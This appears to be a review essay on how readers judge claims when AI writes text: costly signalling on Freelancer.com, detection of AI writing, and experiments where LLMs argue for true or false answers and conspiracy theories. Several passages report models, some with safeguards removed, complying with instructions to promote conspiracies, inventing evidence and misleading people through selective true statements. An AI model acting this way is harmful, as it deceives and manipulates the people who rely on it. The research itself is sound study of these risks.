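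People might still be safe without a track record if true answers were easier to argue for. Jones and colleagues tested whether arguments for true conclusions persuade more than arguments for false ones, a difference called the truth advantage. They combined the first conversations from all four experiments with the last ones from Experiments 1, 2 and 4, because the adviser's record could not bias the comparison in these conversations. LLMs persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, even lower than the 1.2 for judging whether strangers are lying.

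The advantage was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of it came from people who were confident and right and did not change their answers. Confidence protected them because they knew something, so it is of little use to people who ask about a subject because they know little about it.

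True answers also had an advantage only when people had a conversation with the adviser. In Experiment 3, when the adviser gave only an answer, people without feedback accepted 25% of the true answers they disagreed with and 32% of the false ones. Arguing may expose a false position because some falsehoods are hard to defend. For example, Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it stopped arguing for it and gave the right answer in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never did this in 702 conversations, but the researchers did not test it on that question.

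In Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that the gap differs between humans and GPT-5. Still, humans did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had earlier rejected, succeeding 26% of the time. People may find it hard to argue well for something they think is false. If so, listeners have some protection against human advisers that they can't count on with an LLM.

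### An announcement without a proof

In December 2026 the public had to judge an important technical claim almost entirely by who was making it. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods because publishing them would help attackers. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

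Outside cryptographers had no argument to examine, so they could judge the claim no better than a novice could, but there was a track record to consider. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two earlier attacks, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK result is very easy to check. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster.

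The companies had a reason to exaggerate the discovery, because it advertises how capable their models are and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) called the offerings potentially record-breaking. But the companies had reported the discovery to a government with its own cryptographers, who could have exposed an empty claim.

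The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat calls for more caution. Companies that want customers and investors to stay calm would probably say this whether the danger was small or moderate, so their saying it is weak evidence that the danger is small. An outsider also can't count the US government as an independent source on this point, because the companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the two sides coordinated to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

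The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two official statements from 2 December that seem to conflict. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both can be true if the flaws are serious but nobody can exploit them widely yet. A layperson who read only one statement would have formed a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

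How the companies treat their own systems is better evidence than their reassurance. They are bringing forward their switch to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Hurrying costs money, so a company that thought the weaknesses were trivial would have less reason to do it. But the companies would have had to switch eventually, and the government was urging everyone to hurry. The switch is also only a promise until they finish it. Even then, it would be better evidence that the companies believe what they announced than that they are right.

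Britain's confirmation addresses the second point. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that the British agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use. The agency has no shares to sell, but it learned of the discovery from the United States, so it did not make the discovery independently. By Goldman's argument, its agreement adds nothing if it merely repeated the American briefing, but adds a good deal if its mathematicians worked through the result and would have caught a mistake. The word "valid" suggests that they checked something, though the public can't see what.

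An outsider therefore has good reason to believe the weaknesses are real, but less reason to hold any view about how soon they will matter. As Levy would expect, these reasons depend largely on trust in government agencies, so the British confirmation will do little to persuade someone who distrusts both governments. Even people who reasonably believe the announcement may lack information they need. The Rupture Brief notes that bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and the companies have not said whether this is affected, so someone who owns bitcoin may still not know whether to sell.

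## What happens to these cues when an AI writes the text?

People also judge a claimant by their writing. A long, careful letter suggests to readers that its author knows the subject and took some trouble, even if they can't check anything in it. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes the academic paper as a kind of proof of work. Reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. This did little harm when good writing took a lot of effort, but with LLMs it takes almost none.

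### Why good writing used to be evidence

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who can't observe how productive an applicant will be, so they look at education instead. The paper's numerical example applies equally well to written applications.

Suppose half of all applicants are weak and worth 1 to an employer, while the other half are strong and worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose application reaches a certain standard and 1 to everyone else. An application of quality y costs a weak applicant y in time and effort, but costs a strong one only y/2. If the employer sets the standard at 1.5, the applicants face these choices:

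| | Pay minus cost, if the application meets the standard | Pay, if it doesn't | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak applicant | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 | Don't bother |
| Strong applicant | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1 | Write it |
| Weak applicant, costs cut by 99% | 2 − 0.015 = 1.985 | 1 | Write it |
| Strong applicant, costs cut by 99% | 2 − 0.0075 = 1.9925 | 1 | Write it |

In the first two rows, only strong applicants write good applications, so a good application proves that its author is strong. In the last two rows, everyone writes a good application, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An employer who still pays 2 is overpaying, because the average applicant is worth only 1.5.

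The employer could set a much higher standard, and this would work as long as meeting it still cost the strong half as much as the weak. At the original costs, any standard between 1 and 2 separates the two groups, because the weak would also meet a standard below 1 and even the strong would give up on one above 2. With costs at a hundredth of their old level, the standard would have to be between 100 and 200. But if an LLM does all the writing, the cost is the same for both groups and no standard can separate them. As *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) puts it, AI weakens the signal by reducing the difference in cost.

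Applicants don't necessarily lose by this. If the employer paid everyone the average of 1.5, weak applicants would get more than before, and so would strong ones, who used to keep only 1.25 after the cost of writing. But the employer can no longer tell strong applicants from weak ones, and someone reading an unverified claim is in the same position as the employer.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

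On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. For *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an LLM score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how specifically each one addressed the job.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. That is a large effect, given that the average winning bid was about $113 and workers spent an average of only about a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. Still, tailoring was an indirect sign of effort, because workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals. If hired, those workers were also more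 likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In applications from late March 2024 onwards, the same advantage was worth $14.85. Employers cared less about the differences between proposals, even though scores varied more than before. They had good reason to care less, because a tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer to write scored lower.

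Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers struggled to compete on price because they tended to need higher pay, and their profiles revealed little about their ability. Employers were about as well off as before, since they paid less for worse workers. Proposals in the real market still carry some information, because tailoring kept more than half its value.

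*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looked more closely at the AI tool, which Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 to draft proposals at one click. Workers sent more than three quarters of these drafts within a minute. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant) fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool, which suggests that employers recognised some of them. But it also fell by 36% for proposals written without it, so workers who wrote their own got less credit for tailoring them. Both studies use the same platform, so the second can't show whether this happens elsewhere.

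Some evidence comes from other settings. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which LLMs improved cover letters, especially for weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interviews. The LLMs mainly improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

### When AI helps the experts more

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that AI writing help can make applicants harder or easier to judge, depending on whom it helps most. If it improves weak applicants' writing more than strong applicants', readers have more trouble telling the two groups apart. If it helps strong applicants much more, the gap widens and readers can judge better than before.

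In 2023, Cowgill and his colleagues tested how ChatGPT affects people's ability to recognise experts from their writing. They had 343 people write pitches for jobs or business ideas. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, who had experience of hiring or investing in those fields, judged whether the writers were experts. ChatGPT made their judgements 4–9% less accurate on average, but more accurate for writers from non-English-speaking countries. The researchers suggest that experts from these countries knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to get good results from ChatGPT, while non-experts did not.

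The average loss is much smaller than the fall on Freelancer.com, but the first figure measures how often evaluators were wrong, and the second measures how much weight employers gave to tailoring. The evaluators also knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with, whereas readers usually don't know whether AI helped with a text.

### Scientific papers

Complex writing in a scientific paper used to be a modest sign of quality. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. It measured complexity by sentence and word length. Its rough measure of quality was whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

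More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without an LLM, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, and when promotional language was measured instead of complexity. This goes further than Spence's example, in which the signal becomes worthless, because complex prose in an LLM-assisted paper was a sign that the paper was worse.

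Kusumegi and colleagues inferred LLM use from the words in each abstract, based on how abstracts from before ChatGPT differed from versions that an LLM had rewritten. This method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edited the LLM's output. If careless scientists edit least, their papers will be overrepresented among those it detects, and part of the reversal may reflect carelessness rather than LLM use. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, and papers posted in early 2024 had only a few months to be published.

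### From employers to the general public

Employers and peer reviewers have more reason than most readers to notice that a cue has stopped working. An employer who hires someone because of a well-written proposal soon finds out whether the work is good. On Freelancer.com, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired shortly before the AI tool arrived and by 29% among those who hadn't. Cui and colleagues can't show that hiring experience caused the difference, but we would expect such a difference if people learn from results.

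Someone who reads a persuasive article about a diet may never find out whether it was right. In the experiments with AI advisers in the previous section, people learned little about an adviser's reliability without feedback. The public will therefore probably keep trusting good writing for longer than employers did. If dishonest claimants use AI most, relying on that cue is worse than having no cue at all. Nataliya Wright, one of the researchers in the ChatGPT experiments, thinks their findings apply to almost any field that involves both persuasion and expertise, including sales and politics, according to Columbia Business School. The experiments covered only hiring and investment.

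### Can readers recognise AI-written text?

Most studies find that readers can't recognise AI-written text. If they could, they could discount its polish and still give people credit for writing well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions, such as those on dating or job sites, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The signs people look for can also mislead them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) gives the example of assuming that personal pronouns indicate a human author.

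Professional readers don't seem to do much better when they aren't looking for AI. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) describes a field experiment at a British university in which AI-written exam answers went almost entirely unnoticed and got higher marks than real students' answers.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports the JudgeGPT study, in which people rated pieces of news on two separate scales, one for whether a human or a machine had written them and one for whether they were real or fake. In 2,318 judgements by 1,054 participants, machine-written and human-written pieces got practically the same ratings for origin (d = 0.04). The machine-written pieces came from six LLMs, some small enough to run on a home computer, and participants could not reliably recognise the output of any of them.

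This result agrees with earlier work but adds little weight to it. About 98% of the pieces were machine-written, so if people saw them in that proportion, only around 46 judgements were about human writing. With so few, the true difference could be as large as about d = 0.3, which is small but not zero. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Each participant reportedly rated at least five pieces, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.

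Some people are very good at telling whether an AI wrote a text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 articles and say whether a human or an AI had written each one. Five of them often used LLMs for their own writing, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training, and they still did well when the AI text had been paraphrased to disguise it. They relied heavily on particular words, but also on subtler features.

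These readers judged whole articles, and five people voting together make fewer mistakes than one. The articles also came from models that are now old, and readers who know one model's style may not recognise the next one's. Still, the result shows that people who knew what AI text of that period looked like could recognise it. As more people use LLMs every day, more of them may learn to do so.

### A machine author and a false claim

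Even a perfect eye for AI text wouldn't tell a reader what to believe. An LLM can write a correct summary of a medical trial, and a person can invent one. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judged both the origin and the truth of AI-written news:

| AI-written item | Correctly identified as AI-written | Correctly judged true or false |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.6% | 65.8% |
| False | 58.6% | 75.1% |

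Participants were much better at judging whether an item was true than whether a person or an AI wrote it. They were also more likely to identify AI as the author when the item was false, perhaps because they took anything that seemed wrong as a sign of AI. If so, their guess about the author depended on their judgement of the item's truth, so it couldn't help them make that judgement.

Whether an AI or a person wrote an article is, by itself, weak evidence of whether the article is true. Suppose that 20% of AI-written articles on some subject are false, and 10% of human-written ones. A reader who recognises and rejects every AI-written article will reject four true articles for each false one, and will still believe the false human-written articles unless something else shows that they are false.

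Knowing that an AI wrote a text helps readers decide how much weight to give its style. In the preprint study, complex prose was a good sign in one group of papers and a bad sign in the other, so a reader who didn't know which group a paper belonged to couldn't tell what complex prose meant. Recruiters have the same problem with tailored cover letters. When recruiters in the cover-letter experiments learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

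*Interrupting the Chain* also warns that, since people seldom recognise truthful AI text, a dishonest claimant could use it to build a good track record with little effort before starting to lie.

### Long and confident answers

AI answers also tend to be long and confident. In a person, both are weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who knows little about tax law soon runs out of things to say about it, and anyone who speaks with certainty risks embarrassment if they are wrong. An LLM can write five confident paragraphs as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so length and tone lose their value as evidence for the same reason a tailored job application does.

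People still respond to these cues when an AI writes the text. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants LLMs' answers to test questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. Similarly, in the experiments on scientific explanations, padding an explanation with empty wording raised its rating.

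The researchers also reworded the explanations to express more doubt when a model's internal confidence was lower, as estimated from the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. People's confidence then came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording became informative again because doubtful phrases now appeared more often with wrong answers.

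An LLM's wording can help readers judge its reliability only if the developer or user wants its doubts to show. A dishonest person can tell an LLM to sound certain regardless of its internal confidence, or delete the doubtful phrases before publishing. Readers who have learned from honest chatbots that confident wording means a reliable answer might trust the dishonest text more.

### What people use instead, and who loses

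Spence assumed that job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and said that the cost of signalling serves as a substitute. When that cost disappears, people rely on reputation again if they can. On Freelancer.com, the value employers placed on a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation, a score based mostly on past work and reviews, rose from $27.96 to $46.24 by 2024. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and callbacks grew by 22% after the AI tool arrived, although the link with final job offers didn't change significantly.

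Relying more on workers' records favours established workers over newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, workers who had never won a job on the platform sent about 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, just as records came to matter more. Records also don't fully replace the information employers lost. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and the other visible facts about a worker account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed, but those totals wouldn't show whether a better newcomer had lost out.

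Something similar may happen in science. Scientists who began using LLMs posted more papers, and the increase was largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute this to LLMs making it easier to write in a second language. They warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely on authors' pedigrees and universities instead, which would undo some of these researchers' gains.

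Employers have other options that are fairer to newcomers. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. In the ChatGPT experiments, evaluators' demand for costlier checks, such as background investigations, also rose by 6–9%. But a member of the public reading about a new treatment can't test the author. If they fall back on reputation, they will believe well-known institutions and ignore an unknown researcher who may be right.

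Reputation can also become easy to fake. A rating on Freelancer.com comes from an employer who has hired the worker, which makes a false one expensive. On a site where anyone can post a review, an LLM can write a thousand, so a reader who turns from the text to the reviews is again judging by words that take almost no effort to produce.

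## Are AI systems as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths?

Fluent writing has lost much of its value as evidence, but the content of an argument may still favor the truth, because true conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that if strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and AI makes arguments very easy to produce, the better-supported side should tend to win. Readers wouldn't need to check anything for this to happen.

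They also describe the less hopeful possibility that people respond to anything that looks like a fact, true or not. A persuader willing to invent evidence would then do as well as an honest one, and might do better, because it could say whatever was most convincing.

### A quiz with a persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people to take a quiz and had 354 others act as persuaders, who tried to influence the answers. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, including trivia and forecasts of future events. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM made by Anthropic.

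For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that the persuader might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

The table shows how often quiz takers chose the right answer. The last column averages the two before it to give their accuracy when a persuader argues for the truth half the time.

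| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Truthful half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude moved people further than human persuaders did in both directions, and the two effects cancelled out. People who heard its arguments on all ten questions did no better overall than people who heard none. (They did 1.4 points worse, but that is well within the margin of error.)

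By the same arithmetic, listening to Claude would be worthwhile only if it argued for the truth on more than 55% of the questions. If it did so on 90% of them, quiz takers would score almost 80%. This assumes that they would react the same way whatever the mix of true and false answers. The benefit of listening therefore depended mainly on the share of Claude's answers that were true, because quiz takers were not good enough at rejecting the false ones.

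Claude's arguments made quiz takers more likely to choose the answer it argued for, by 12 percentage points when that answer was right and 15 when it was wrong. Quiz takers still chose Claude's answer more often when it was right (82% of the time) than when it was wrong (45%), but they already chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30% with no persuader.

A fairer comparison might measure the share of answers each kind of argument changed, out of those it could have changed. Out of every 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without Claude. Its true arguments corrected 12 of those 30, or about 41%, while its false arguments spoiled 15 of the other 70, or about 22%. On this measure, the true arguments were nearly twice as persuasive as the false ones.

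That advantage may come entirely from what quiz takers already knew. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70% on a test with two options. They knew more than half of the answers they got right, but guessed all the ones they got wrong. If Claude's false arguments changed only guesses, they changed 15 of the 30 correct guesses in every 100 answers, which is slightly more than its true arguments did. Real quiz takers also hold some wrong beliefs firmly, so not all of their wrong answers are guesses. But this explanation fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that the truth advantage nearly disappears when people are unsure of their answer.

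Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese LLM, and a partly different set of questions. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% when DeepSeek argued for the right answers and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong ones. If DeepSeek had argued for the right answer half the time, people would have scored 70.7%, nearly five points lower than they did alone. Liu and colleagues warn that because people did fairly well alone, their scores had more room to fall than to rise.

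Claude's influence also declined during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Some quiz takers seem to have noticed Claude arguing for a wrong answer and trusted it less afterward. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's later advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. This gap can't be entirely due to some people being harder to persuade, because the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference. People can apparently use what they know about one question to judge a persuader's advice on another.

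### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Across four experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Participants started near the middle of the scale (the average was 55 in the first experiment), so their belief had about as much room to rise as to fall. An LLM then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again.

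An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

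One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o's replies supported the claim with invented evidence, and the participant ended the conversation 99% confident.

Neither experiment included a control group that talked to the AI about something else. Earlier experiments of the same kind did, and those groups showed practically no change, so the conversations themselves probably caused most of the change in these two.

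Participants also rated the misleading AI more favourably, so a pleasant and informative conversation was no sign that the AI was telling the truth. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the AI that argued against the theories (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to it, and they found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest it seemed less adversarial because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI arguing against the theory had to challenge their judgement.

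### Why a false argument can keep up

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests how false arguments can compete with true ones. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 LLMs about political issues. The conversations covered 707 issues in total. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not talked to a persuasive AI.

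The study tested eight different instructions for the LLMs. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points. Telling it to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to information about the listener added less than half a point.

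The researchers then measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model made in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models whose final training was done by commercial developers.

A later experiment gives better evidence that the amount of information matters, because the researchers controlled how much the AI could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set LLMs against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI still beat the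 debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

The researchers then slowed the AI down and limited its messages to human length. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The restrictions also made the AI less enjoyable to talk to, so the number of claims may not explain the whole change. But the ratings that fell the most were for how strong participants found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

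Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, without a detectable gain in persuasiveness. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because at 0.3 points per claim, the expected gain would be about half a point, too small for the experiment to detect.

It is less clear why more claims persuade. Each one might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Listeners might also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. It is reasonable to be moved by many facts if they are true and nobody has picked them to mislead. But all three explanations would apply equally well to false claims that the listener believed.

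Listeners seldom have time to find out whether an AI system's claims are true. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, so one with 37 claims would include a new claim about every 23 seconds.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 study, an LLM with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of them, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate, so the models were mostly telling the truth. But the changes that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

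| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Combining the most persuasive options, compared with the average condition | +6.5 points | −14.0 points |
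| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | No clear effect | +4.9 points |

(The first and last rows are for Llama models, which anyone can download and train further.)

The instruction to use facts and evidence had the same drawback. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Listeners therefore heard at least 15 accurate claims instead of at most about 8, and at least 9 inaccurate claims instead of at most about 2.

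The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. That test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of well-supported ones and turns to doubtful ones.

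People in the 2026 experiments barely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

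Most of the statements in these two studies were opinions about policy, which are not simply true or false, so the studies can't show whether true conclusions are more persuasive than false ones. But listeners in the studies gave about as much weight to false evidence as to true evidence, which removes the main reason to expect true conclusions to be more persuasive.

### When the AI may use only accurate claims

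If a persuader can't invent evidence, the quality of the real evidence should matter more. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued for.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
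|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Telling the AI to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by more than half and made no clear difference to its power to argue against them. The hopeful hypothesis predicts this advantage for truth, but it appeared only with that instruction.

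It worked in two ways. First, GPT-4o did not promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Second, when GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect on belief was about 64% of the usual size. Based on these figures, the two changes appear to have contributed about equally to the result.

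A fourth experiment compared four newer models, each with its developer's normal safeguards. The researchers allowed all four to invent evidence. The table shows the results when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
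| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When told to argue against the conspiracy theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. So Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive for the theories than against them, while Gemini was more persuasive against them.

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to mislead. In 62.5% of the conversations it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and in another 16% it refused to take part. An advanced model can therefore favour the truth without a special instruction from the user, but the other three show that not all capable models do. Newer models may behave differently.

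Of the three models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini made the most false claims and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result fits the finding that an AI's persuasiveness does not come from falsehoods.

An accuracy rule also protects people only if whoever runs the AI wants it to be accurate. In the 2025 study, picking the most persuasive replies made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on their own computer, where no company's safeguards apply. A chatbot company's accuracy rule can protect its own customers, but not the people a propagandist targets with a different model.

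### Misleading people with true statements

Even under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It made a few false claims, but most were true. In all three experiments with GPT-4o, arguing for a theory raised belief even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

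In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) study paltering, which means misleading someone by saying true things. They distinguish it from ordinary lying, in which the speaker says something false, and from lying by omission, in which the speaker misleads by staying silent. They found that paltering is common in negotiations.

For example, the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, in *How should we address stories of death after vaccination?*, describes a widely read article about a doctor who died of a rare clotting disorder shortly after a first COVID-19 vaccination. The death was real, but headlines about such cases often didn't mention that these deaths were extremely rare, or that nobody was certain the vaccine had caused them. A reader could accept every word and still come away believing that vaccination was more dangerous than it was.

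The journalists may not have meant to mislead anyone. A campaigner who collected such stories and passed them on to frighten people would be paltering. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a factual article of this kind, which carried no warning, with a false post about microchips in the vaccine that fact-checkers had flagged. Fact-checkers who check each statement separately would find nothing wrong with the article.

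Selected facts can be worthless as evidence even when they are all true. Suppose 100 facts bear on whether a vaccine is safe. If it is safe, 10 of them look bad for it, and if it is dangerous, 60 do. Someone who reports 10 facts at random will report about one bad fact if the vaccine is safe and about six if it is dangerous, so the report is informative. A campaigner who wants the vaccine to look dangerous can report 10 bad facts in either case. That report is equally likely whether the vaccine is safe or dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the listener learns nothing about safety from it.

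The same campaigner could not find 30 true facts against a safe vaccine. A long list of true statements for a false conclusion is therefore harder to assemble than a short one, which may be partly why the accuracy rule weakened the case for the conspiracy theories more than the case against them. But the length of the list helps listeners only if they know the statements are true, because otherwise the campaigner can invent the other 20.

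Costello and colleagues distinguish between the local truth of each statement and the global truth of the conclusion. Instructing a model to use only accurate claims controls local truth. To control global truth, the model would also have to check whether its facts, taken together, give a fair picture. GPT-4o sometimes seems to have done this when it abandoned the side it was assigned.

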